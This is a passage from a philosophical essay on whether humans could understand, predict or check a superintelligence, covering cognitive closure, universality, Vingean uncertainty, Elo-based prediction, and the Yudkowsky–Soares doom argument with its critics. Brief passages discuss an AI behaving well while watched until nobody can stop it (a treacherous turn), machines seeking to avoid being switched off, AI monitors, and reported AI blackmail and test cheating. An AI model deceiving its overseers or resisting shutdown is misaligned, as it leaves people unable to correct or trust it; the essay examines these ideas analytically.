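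Wolpert's statistical argument is less persuasive. Humans can say that every other species that has lived on Earth lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating chances from a run of identical results, says that after *n* cases with the same result, the chance of that result in the next case is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion deficient species on the list, the chance that humans are not deficient is about one in a billion. Wolpert calls the argument crude. Its flaw is that it treats humans as the next species drawn at random, when humans are the ones who made the list. They know the other species are deficient because they have found out things those species couldn't, and a species with no deficiencies would make the same list.

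Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of human knowledge. Every mathematical proof is a finite sequence of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Physicists state their theories in mathematics, so physics has the same form, as does human conversation. Some writers think it marvellously lucky that the way people talk suits the laws of nature. Wolpert thinks an ant that could describe its world only in pheromone trails would think itself just as lucky, and would be just as unaware of everything the trails left out.

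Wolpert suggests that human mathematics might be missing proofs that are infinitely long, or that run continuously instead of step by step. Logicians have studied systems with infinitely long sentences, but only through journal articles of finite length. Wolpert thinks they have only built structures that "point at" such a mathematics, without being able to grasp it.

The worry illustrated by the ant applies to the machines people are likely to build as well as to people. A digital computer's programs, memory and output are also finite strings from a finite alphabet, usually of two symbols. If finite strings leave out most of reality, they do so for a superintelligence running on such a computer too. Wolpert also discusses "hyper-computers" that could complete infinitely many steps, including proposals to put a computer on a rocket travelling at nearly the speed of light. A mind of that sort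 might be closed to people in the way he fears. But people are not trying to align, regulate or outbid such a mind, and most forecasts of superintelligence don't involve one.

Wolpert admits that his own essay consists of finite strings of symbols, so by its own argument it might be missing facts that refute it. He answers that a mere possibility is no reason to disbelieve anything. For example, quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that a lion will appear beside you on the sofa, but physicists disregard it. That seems right, but much of what he says about the world beyond the strings is also merely possible, which is not enough reason to believe it.

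### Picturing and representing

Replying to the pessimists in *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that talk of closure conflates two predicaments. They distinguish representational closure, in which people can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world, from imaginative closure, in which people have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

People can work out facts about an object they can't picture. Nobody can visualise a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, the way they visualise a cube, but its corners are easy to count. Two digits, each 0 or 1, are enough to label the four corners of a square. A cube needs three digits, which give eight labels, and a tesseract needs four, which give sixteen. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in a single digit, so four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract. Multiplying sixteen corners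 by four gives 64, but this counts every edge twice, once at each end, so the tesseract has 32 edges.

Quantum mechanics is a more serious case. It predicts the results of experiments with extreme accuracy, yet the physicist Richard Feynman thought he could safely say that nobody understood it. Boudry and colleagues use it to pose a dilemma for McGinn. If the quantum world is closed to human minds, then people can do excellent science on something closed to them, and may yet do so on consciousness. If it isn't, then the dizziness McGinn feels when he thinks about consciousness is poor evidence of closure, because physicists felt much the same about quantum mechanics and carried on.

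The distinction also matters for superintelligence. In the 1998 debate over Vinge's singularity, Bostrom asked what it would feel like to live in a universe designed to contain as much pleasure as possible. He allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but only when it comes to imagining such an experience. He denied that this would stop people from learning a good deal about how posthumans think and behave.

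Boudry and colleagues also object that the pessimists consider only a single unaided brain. No one can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but it would be odd to say that humans are closed to it, since instruments turn it into something they can see. Writing similarly extends memory, and climate scientists use computers for calculations no brain could do. The most important aid is other people. The physicists involved in discovering the Higgs boson understand the discovery between them, though probably no individual understands every detail. Because people can combine such aids in endless ways and keep inventing new ones, Boudry and colleagues see no definite point at which understanding must stop.

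They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens conclude that these apes will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes, because they evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Human biology has hardly changed since, but humans now understand curved space-time. The aliens' reasoning is nearly the same as Wolpert's argument from the savanna, so the example counts directly against his argument.

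However, the example doesn't rule out thoughts that are closed to us. Histories of science record what people have worked out, so they wouldn't include a truth that was closed to human minds. Boudry and colleagues allow for this, and say only that the pessimists' verdict is premature. They also expect that people nearing a limit would find each advance harder than the last, without reaching a particular step that nobody could take. The physicist Max Planck thought advances were already getting harder in his day.

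Intuition can improve as well. Physicists explained the atom by comparing it with the solar system. The solar system had once been baffling too, and Newton explained it by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Most such comparisons fail at some point, and students then drop them. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to calculate everything and trust the result, but an expert often knows roughly what the answer will be beforehand and can sense that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake. So even the limit on what people can imagine moves with practice, though it may never disappear.

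The appeal to aids is harder to assess when one of the aids is an artificial mind. Boudry and colleagues ask the pessimists to show that no possible combination of aids, including future ones, would bring a solution any closer. A superintelligence would be one such aid. If a person asks it a question and receives a correct answer, the person and the machine together have the answer, much as the physicists together have their answer about the Higgs boson. But the physicists could question one another, and each of them understood a substantial part. A person who understands only the machine's final sentence has no comparable share in the understanding. Aids extend a person's understanding only if the person still does some of the understanding, and the arguments about aids leave open how much.

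### Being able to ask

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a different reason to think that humans are not in the same position as other animals. People are puzzled by consciousness and can say why, whereas a monkey has never wondered about electrons. Boudry and colleagues quote Dennett's remark that anyone who frames a question and declares it unanswerable has "set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong". Once someone has framed a question, other people start working on it.

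McGinn had already answered something like this. He imagined a creature whose mind worked as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea copied from something perceived. The creature might see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never find the explanation, because it could never perceive a molecule and so could never form the idea of one. Small children, too, often ask questions whose answers they can't yet understand.

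McGinn's example shows that a creature could ask a question without being able to answer it, but the creature is invented, so the example doesn't show that any real mind has been permanently in that position. He suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds of this kind, though no one has observed them asking such questions. Dennett's point therefore still counts as evidence, though not as proof, because every mind that people confidently call closed to a subject is also, as far as anyone can tell, unable to ask about it. People have no example of a mind that can ask about a subject, as theirs can, and is known to be closed to it.

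In a later essay, *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn suggests that people may be "semi-closed" to some questions, able to ask only an inferior version with a false assumption or a confusion built into it. They would think they were more or less on the right track, like children who ask ill-formed questions without realising it. McGinn points out that nobody could give a clear example, because that would require stating the proper question.

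This applies naturally to a superintelligence. People would ask what it wants and why it did what it did, and those questions might suit it no better than "Where does the fire go when the candle goes out?" suits combustion. But people have replaced many bad questions with better ones, including the one about the candle. They are stuck with a bad question only if they can't form the concepts in the better one. Semi-closure therefore depends on the original kind of closure being real and isn't separate evidence for it.

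Wolpert goes further. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, doesn't understand physics, and it also lacks the idea of a question. He asks whether humans might just as completely lack something as basic to understanding as questions and answers. Dennett's reply doesn't apply here, because people could not have asked the question that would start the process. For the same reason, nobody could have evidence that the missing thing exists, apart from the general point that humans are animals too.

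### Goldfish and universal explainers

Robin Hanson's 1998 reply to Vinge gives a reason to think the general reflection is misleading. Hanson denied the assumption behind Vinge's goldfish comparison, that each creature on a scale of intelligence fails to understand those well above it. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between restricted systems, which can express or calculate only certain things, and general ones, which can express a huge range of claims. Animals have impressive particular skills but very little ability to abstract from their experience or communicate it. Humans crossed the line when they acquired a general language.

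According to Hanson, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly, and then on how much it knows about minds. The goldfish can't think abstractly, so it would be just as unable to understand a fairly stupid human, or another goldfish, as a clever human. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a gap in intelligence. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or understand an explanation of them. He mentioned how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He also thought that individuals have limits on the complexity they can handle but that humanity as a whole does not.

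Vinge had already argued against the idea that a greater mind would just be a faster one. In 1993 he called a human-like mind run at high speed "weak superhumanity". At a million times normal speed, one day outside would be about 2,700 years inside, and he expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. To suggest the difference, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and then asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would "add up to any human insight", which it presumably wouldn't. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is close to Vinge's strong form.

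The example of the sped-up dog shows that speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. Hanson could agree, since on his account a dog lacks general abstraction however fast its mind runs. The example would count against him only if it showed that humans lack some ability too, and it can't show that because the mind being sped up is a dog's. Human history offers a rough equivalent for people. The creatures that Boudry's alien anthropologists left behind had almost the same brains people have now, and over the next 40,000 years humans reached insights that would have astonished those creatures. This took many lives and a great deal of writing, but dogs have lived beside humans for thousands of years without making any comparable progress.

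The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim than Hanson. In passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if brains merely lack speed and memory, people can add both with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no computer could supply, he says, Rees is just restating the claim that the world is not explicable. Deutsch considers this an appeal to the supernatural, and says that people who want a realm only superhumans can understand might as well have kept the Greek myths.

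The first half of the dilemma is strong, but the second needs more argument. Something might be explicable to one kind of mind and closed to another, which is what McGinn means when he says that closure doesn't make nature miraculous. That possibility contradicts Deutsch's view that humans can explain whatever is explicable, but he can't assume that view, because it is what he set out to defend. His point about arbitrariness is better. Anyone can claim anything about a realm that humans could never understand, and no evidence would favor one version over another. That is a good reason to leave such a realm out of a scientific theory, but it doesn't prove that no such realm exists.

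### Four claims about universality

Deutsch defends his view on the grounds that computers and brains are universal. "Universal" covers several claims here, some better established than others.

| Claim | What it states | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Universal machine | One machine can imitate every other machine of Alan Turing's type, given a description of it and unlimited memory | Theorem (Turing, 1936) |
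| Church–Turing thesis | Whatever a person can work out by following fixed rules, such a machine can compute | Widely accepted thesis |
| Deutsch's principle | A universal computer can simulate any physical process | Claim about physics |
| Universal explanation | People can understand anything that can be explained | Conjecture |

Turing's theorem is about abstract machines and holds regardless of how brains work. The Church–Turing thesis connects those machines with the informal idea of following rules, so argument and experience can support it, but mathematics alone can't settle it. The essay *Quantized* explains that Deutsch's principle goes well beyond Turing's informal arguments, and that people might one day prove it from the laws of physics.

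If the first three claims are true, a universal computer could simulate a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be a physical process. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out the steps of a universal computer, so that person could carry out every step the superintelligence takes and arrive at the same outputs. A goldfish can't do this for a human, even in principle. In this one respect, the relation between humans and a superintelligence differs in kind from the relation between goldfish and humans, which is a serious problem for the snail analogy.

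It still doesn't follow that the person would understand anything. Deutsch is confident that people can understand whatever can be explained, and is more tentative only about machines. His "guess" is that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he assumes that there are no separate levels between an AI and a universal explainer. His evidence is limited because it comes from one case, humans, in whom the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together in a single jump.

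### Following the steps

Readers discussing Deutsch's argument in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* distinguish between executing a procedure and understanding it. One compares a person simulating a greater mind to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book that tells him which characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think someone in the room is fluent, but the man doesn't understand Chinese, even if something else there does.

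The same reader imagines explaining to his kindergarten self what group theory, an area of algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child knew some arithmetic and could have learned the rules of Boolean logic, so he could have performed every operation in the explanation. But he would have had no idea why he was performing each one or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing.

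These are good tests of understanding, and a person working through a superintelligence's calculations with a pencil would probably fail all of them. Another reader saw that this is a problem for the universality argument. If understanding is only computing, Turing's theorem applies, but it shows only that people can understand in the way the man in the room does. If understanding is something richer, people may well be capable of it in every case, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. People also can't check by looking for an idea they can't think of, since the most they could notice is their own confusion.

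Others object that humans aren't universal machines even in the thin sense. A universal machine has unlimited memory and can run any program, but nobody can wipe and reload a brain, and it may have fixed structures that learning can't change. The usual answer is that people can make more memory when they need it. Whether that is enough depends on how much they need, and Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that they would need far too much when faced with a superintelligence.

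Yampolskiy compares people with weaker classes of automata, the abstract machines that computer scientists use to study which patterns a device can recognise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether brackets are balanced in arbitrarily long strings, because it would have to count the open brackets, and a long enough string can have more of them than the automaton has states. A pushdown automaton can do this because it also has a stack, a memory in which items are added and removed only at the top. But it can't recognise some patterns that stronger machines can. Yampolskiy argues that people will similarly fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. People keep about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that kept a trillion would seem to them to have an infinite memory.

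The comparison doesn't quite support a difference in kind between people and the machine. If a finite automaton gets an unlimited tape that it can read, write and erase, it becomes a Turing machine, and no ordinary computer belongs to a stronger class. A human brain with a pencil and paper is in roughly that position. Yampolskiy grants the main point, writing that people and superintelligent systems are not in the same class "in practice", "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". He is describing a vast difference in resources, which is not enough to support the snail analogy.

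Yampolskiy also sets an unusually high standard for comprehension. He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of *completely* understanding a *wholly accurate* explanation of certain decisions. His example is a system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. If it lists every fact and its weight, nobody learns much. If it names only the two most important facts, the explanation is clear but leaves out 98 others that might have changed the result. He applies the same standard to humans, who can't explain how they recognise faces, and concludes that all sufficiently complex minds are unexplainable. He may well be right, but by this standard people don't comprehend each other either, so the result doesn't set a superintelligence apart from humans.

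### A trillion steps

The practical difference is large. Suppose a machine reaches a conclusion in a trillion operations. A person who followed them at one a second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years, while a computer that performs a billion operations a second would finish in less than seventeen minutes. Ten thousand people who divided the work equally would need a little over three years if none of them had to wait for another's result, but in a long chain of reasoning most of them would have to wait.

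Someone deciding whether to trust a machine, or whether to unplug it, has hours or months. Even if universality means they could understand the conclusion after 32,000 years, they are no better off when they have to decide than if they could never understand it. For such decisions, the defenders of the analogy are right that people could be as lost as an animal, though they may have been wrong about why.

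It would take 32,000 years to follow every step, but people seldom understand things that way. A program that adds up all the whole numbers from one to a trillion, one at a time, performs about a trillion operations. Someone who pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, sees that there are half a trillion pairs, each adding up to a trillion and one. Multiplying the two gives the total, 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000, and the person understands why it is correct. One of the readers who discussed Deutsch similarly said that he understands some things without computing them at all.

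Not every long computation has such a shortcut. Yampolskiy cites the counting argument from data compression that no method can shorten every long string without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Some of a superintelligence's decisions might depend on so much detail that nobody, including the machine, could summarize them without losing accuracy. But it would be strange if all its decisions were like that. A decision that works in the real world usually works because of some regularity in the world, and regularities make short explanations possible. How much of a superintelligence's reasoning people could follow in a lifetime depends on how often it relied on regularities with a short description, and nobody knows how to estimate that in advance.

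## Predicting what a stronger mind achieves without predicting its moves

People who can't follow a stronger mind's reasoning may still know how things will turn out. Early in his writing career, Vinge wanted to follow one of his first stories with a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to decide what a character does next, and can't supply ideas that only a cleverer person would have. But the same author could easily write that the character won a war within a week.

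### Moves and results

*Vingean uncertainty* is Yudkowsky's term for being unable to predict a stronger mind's actions while still being able to predict something about their results. His article *Vingean uncertainty*, on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment, uses Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's exact move, you could play that move yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. Anyone weaker than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves. That includes its programmers, although they knew that it would try to win.

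The argument rules out only complete prediction. A chess beginner can foresee a stronger player's move when there is only one legal move or an undefended queen to capture. Yampolskiy (2019) presents it as a formal impossibility result that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. This still allows rough or occasional predictions, and predictions of results. The limit also applies to machines. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that an AI designing a stronger successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

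A person can be unsure of every move an opponent will make and still be sure of the result, even though the moves determine the result. Yudkowsky explains how by imagining a second opponent. In his example, someone playing Deep Blue writes down at every turn how likely she thinks each legal move is. If she knew nothing about chess, she could give each of White's 20 possible first moves a 5% chance. The second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her percentages. On any single turn she gives the same probabilities to both opponents' moves, but she expects to do far better against RandomBlue.

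She should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from each opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that she missed, so she should lower her estimate of her chances. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad one at random, so she should raise her estimate. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules wouldn't need these indirect clues. People can't do that, so their beliefs about the result contain information that is missing from their beliefs about the separate moves.

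### Putting a number on it

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays chess too weakly to tell their moves apart, and if he had to guess the next move, he would guess the same one for both. His belief is that the game will end in a win for Kasparov, so a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it.

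Elo ratings turn such beliefs into numbers. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the formula gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, that could mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws.

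Chess programs have leads of this size over humans. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish at about 3700, more than 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any human has reached. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates his chance of beating an earlier version at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a lead of about 2,450 points. He thinks his real chance is lower, because he would probably have to stumble on a bug to win.

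The formula's only input is the difference between the two players' ratings, which come from earlier results. It uses no information about their moves or how they think, so it works equally well for people and programs. This is also a reason not to take the 1 in 1.3 million too literally, since no one has played enough games across such a gap to check it.

### Goal, criterion and skill

Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city who doesn't know whether the friend driving her to the airport will turn left at the next junction, but is confident of catching her flight. He says her confidence depends on knowing that her friend wants her to catch it, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. More generally, this kind of prediction requires a known goal, a settled criterion for whether someone has reached it, and evidence of skill in that particular domain, all of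 which chess supplies.

Several readers of the post doubted that the situation had much to do with intelligence. One said that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the cases differ because someone who knows how the ball is likely to bounce at each point can work out that it will reach the bottom, whereas nobody can predict Kasparov's win from the chances of his separate moves without knowing that he is trying to win. A third reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C.

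The thermostat is the better comparison, because it keeps responding to whatever happens until the temperature is right. It suggests that the inference is ordinary and doesn't require special insight into superior minds. It also shows that a predictable result doesn't prove intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) made a similar point about an opponent who moves at random and predictably loses, even though the moves themselves are unpredictable.

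An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can predict little from its skill. If Kasparov is playing a small child, he may be trying to lose without the child noticing, in which case his skill makes a loss more likely. A passenger in a stranger's car can predict that they will arrive wherever the stranger is going, but she still doesn't know where that is. Yudkowsky suggests inferring the goal from what an agent's past actions have achieved. This works well for a chess program after a few games, but less well for a machine that knows people are watching, since a machine planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would behave well until nobody could stop it.

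The inference is weaker outside chess for other reasons too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can set a limit like that on a machine that acts in the wider world. Stockfish's rating is also no evidence of how well it would do at other tasks, such as running an election campaign. And people may not agree on what counts as success, as when they argue for decades about whether an economic reform worked.

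Chance also limits what intelligence can achieve. The cleverest person alive has no advantage at a fair roulette wheel, and in games that mix skill and luck, a better player's advantage shows reliably only over many games. A player who wins 55% of individual games has about an 84% chance of winning most of a 101-game series, and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of a 1,001-game series. A commenter on the LessWrong version of titotal's essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that a struggle for world domination would be more like a single game. The commenter added that being much cleverer than a meteorologist would hardly help anyone predict the weather on one day a year from now.

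Some of these limits hold however intelligent the predictor is. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the machine's disks. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disk, so nobody can predict the path any further. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues from experience with forecasting that beyond a certain time "things become too misty to compute".

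However, a skilled agent often doesn't need to predict far ahead. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that when a person plays pinball, the ball doesn't just fall into the hole. The player can't foresee twelve bounces either, but can hit the ball with the flippers whenever it comes down. A thermostat similarly keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that has to be right from the start, but much less so if the agent can correct the plan along the way. A contest for power would probably allow many corrections, though some mistakes would be final.

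### Supplying the missing goal

Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so predictions of what it would achieve have to be based on something other than knowledge of its goals. People who argue that it would be dangerous usually rely on two ideas that Bostrom named and developed.

The *orthogonality thesis* states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom already held something like it in 1998, when he wrote that a superintelligence might have the sole purpose of turning the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He thought the only implausible part was that anyone would choose to build it. The thesis rests on the idea that being good at finding means is separate from having any particular end. If a programmer reversed a chess program's position scores, the program would search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

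Critics object that understanding changes what one wants, so a mind wise enough to rebuild the universe would see that park benches are not worth it. This assumes that there are truths about what is worth wanting and that every mind that grasps them will act on them. Bostrom replied that the tendency to reject one's given purpose for a worthier one is at most a law of human psychology. His reply seems sound, but the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. To forecast what a machine will do, we also need to know which combinations are likely in machines that people have trained. Goertzel also complained of this gap.

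*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. A machine that makes park benches and a machine that is trying to cure malaria both need energy and materials, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off or gives it another goal. If this is right, an observer could predict some of what a machine would do without knowing its purpose. In Arbital's example, people who found superconducting cables in a huge alien machine could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if nobody knew what the electricity was for. Cegłowski lists a version of the idea among the premises of the case for alarm and calls it the most "unabashedly American" of them. In his version, an AI would try to become a better AI whatever its goals.

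The main objection is that the reasoning applies only to goals without limits. A thermostat has no use for extra power, and a machine that has to make only ten benches needs little wood. Defenders answer that a machine trying to be as certain as possible that there were ten benches could always use more resources for checking. That is true only if there is no limit on how certain the machine needs to be.

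The physicist Michael Nielsen raised a related doubt in 1998, noting that the brilliant Richard Feynman never ran for president and that humans and bacteria can both be called Earth's dominant species, in different senses. Superintelligent machines might similarly occupy a niche where they don't compete with people. Feynman could get most of what he wanted without holding office, and a machine with modest needs might be in the same position. But a machine whose needs kept growing would eventually need resources that people were using.

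### "Easy calls"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this kind of reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to forecast that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. On the companion site, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares such a machine to Stockfish and argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

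The book calls such predictions "easy calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's examples that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose whatever numbers its owner picks, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt although nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. They expect it to use technology that people hadn't thought possible, as the Aztecs hadn't expected guns. They also say their case doesn't require people to understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* compares intelligence to fire, which people understand well enough to use although they can't predict which ember will float away first.

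The comparison with Stockfish can't support the whole forecast, because everyone knows what Stockfish is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). The forecast therefore depends more on the ice cube comparison and on the claim that almost every goal leads to the same result. As Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarises that claim, keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way for the AI to get whatever it ended up wanting.

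But physicists have a well-established way of counting the arrangements of molecules, and they can show that the melted ones vastly outnumber the rest. An "almost all" claim about AI goals is disputed, because there is no agreed way to count goals and engineers don't pick them at random, even if they have poor control over them.

Barnett and his colleagues at the AI company Mechanize dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training an AI will produce strange preferences, much as evolution produced creatures that like ice cream. They say that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network and so gives trainers much closer control. They add that the supposedly alien behaviour described on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, is recognisably human.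 That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but as one commenter on their essay observed, a human who became superintelligent might well cause a disaster too.

Their central complaint is that the theory about AI goals makes no predictions that anyone could test on earlier systems. They are in effect asking what the theory leads us to expect, as Yudkowsky asked of his own belief about Kasparov. Yudkowsky and Soares do claim that their theory predicts present misbehaviour, and that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train AI systems to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. The cases differ, since people know a good deal about what motivates their co-workers. Still, if good behaviour counts for almost nothing, it is hard to see how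 anyone could become very confident that an AI's goals are good or bad.

Other reviewers doubt that a hostile superintelligence would win. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments have. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. People could also ask other AI systems for help, just as a weak chess player can match an engine by playing the moves a copy of it recommends. This is Yudkowsky's argument about Deep Blue in reverse, since anyone who can reproduce the stronger player's moves can play equally well.

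Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise distinguishes intelligence from power. He lists obstacles that people could put in an AI's way, such as tighter security at laboratories and cheap AI monitors that read its messages. He also reports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that people wouldn't know how to keep AI helpers on their side either. Kraus thinks this might be easier than they suppose and might not have to work perfectly.

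Chess offers some evidence on whether skill can make up for a material disadvantage. In 2020 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. Two pawns are a small handicap compared with the advantages a government has over a program on a rented server, and no rating system measures how much intelligence would offset those advantages.

Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it certainly would. He thinks people shouldn't build one whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. This position is easier to defend than the near certainty of the ice cube example, because it requires showing only that a substantial share of the goals an AI might plausibly acquire would be dangerous.

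### What people in 1998 thought they could foresee

When futurists debated Vinge's claim in 1998, Bostrom and Nielsen both denied that the future beyond the singularity was unpredictable. Bostrom added that if it were, nobody would have any reason to try to steer it. Nielsen argued that to predict something is to give some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. By this definition, total unpredictability is an extreme claim, and ruling out even a few possibilities is enough to refute it.

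Nielsen thought physics could rule out some achievements. Physicists have strong reasons to think that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light, because such a signal would make it possible to send messages into the past. This prediction depends only on the physics being right, not on what a superintelligence wants. That makes it one of the safest predictions, though we can infer little from it about how people would fare.

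*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* argues from physics that people would probably at least have considered whatever power source a superintelligence built, because scientists understand energy production so well. This is plausible for energy, but another of Nielsen's examples suggests it is less so elsewhere. In 1982, two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only facts known since the 1920s, so physicists had missed an important consequence of familiar laws for half a century. A stronger mind might find many more such consequences, including some that make new machines possible.

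Nielsen also drew limits from the theory of computation. The problem called Succinct Circuit Value is to work out the output of an enormous network of logic gates from a short description of the network. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary algorithm solves every case efficiently, so even modestly sized cases can be out of reach in practice. The proof applies to any mind that runs on an ordinary computer, however intelligent it is. But it concerns the hardest cases, and a superintelligence could often choose an easier problem or settle for an approximate answer. Nielsen doubted that anyone could say as much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

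If there were several independent, competing agents, Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, an agent would presumably not pay more for something than it would cost to make. This assumes that the agents have fairly consistent preferences and that no single agent has taken control, though Bostrom suspected that there might not be several agents.

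Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This assumes that such travel is practical, that nothing stops the expansion, and that the superintelligence has a use for ever more matter and energy, as instrumental convergence suggests. He used the prediction to reject Vinge's idea that the universe looks lifeless only because advanced aliens are too strange to interact with. If such civilisations usually expanded, and any had arisen nearby long enough ago, people should have seen signs of them. The absence of signs could mean that none arose nearby long enough ago, or that Bostrom was wrong about what they do.

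Bostrom based his boldest prediction on the values of the first superintelligence's creators. Because people would build it, they could influence what it valued, and its technology would then let it reshape the world accordingly. He concluded that the future might follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to a world that contained as much as possible of whatever its makers valued. He thought people could predict how the inhabitants of such a world would behave even if they could not imagine living there. But he recognised that knowing the goal might not be enough, because it could be very hard to work out, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

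The prediction holds only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom thought they would unless they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also reason from a machine's values to the fate of the world, expect the builders to fail.

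## Checking an answer one could not have found

People who can't foresee what a stronger mind will come up with may still be able to judge it afterwards. For example, finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if one tries the primes in order, but checking that the answer is 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication.

The difference grows quickly with the length of the number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that in September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored a 260-digit number from an old code-breaking challenge. The computation took about 4,900 days of processing, spread over many graphics chips, and cost an estimated $414,000. Multiplying two factors of about 130 digits each takes around 17,000 single-digit multiplications. A careful person could confirm the result by hand within a week, without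 having to trust Lu, his chips or the AI agents that helped him with the software.

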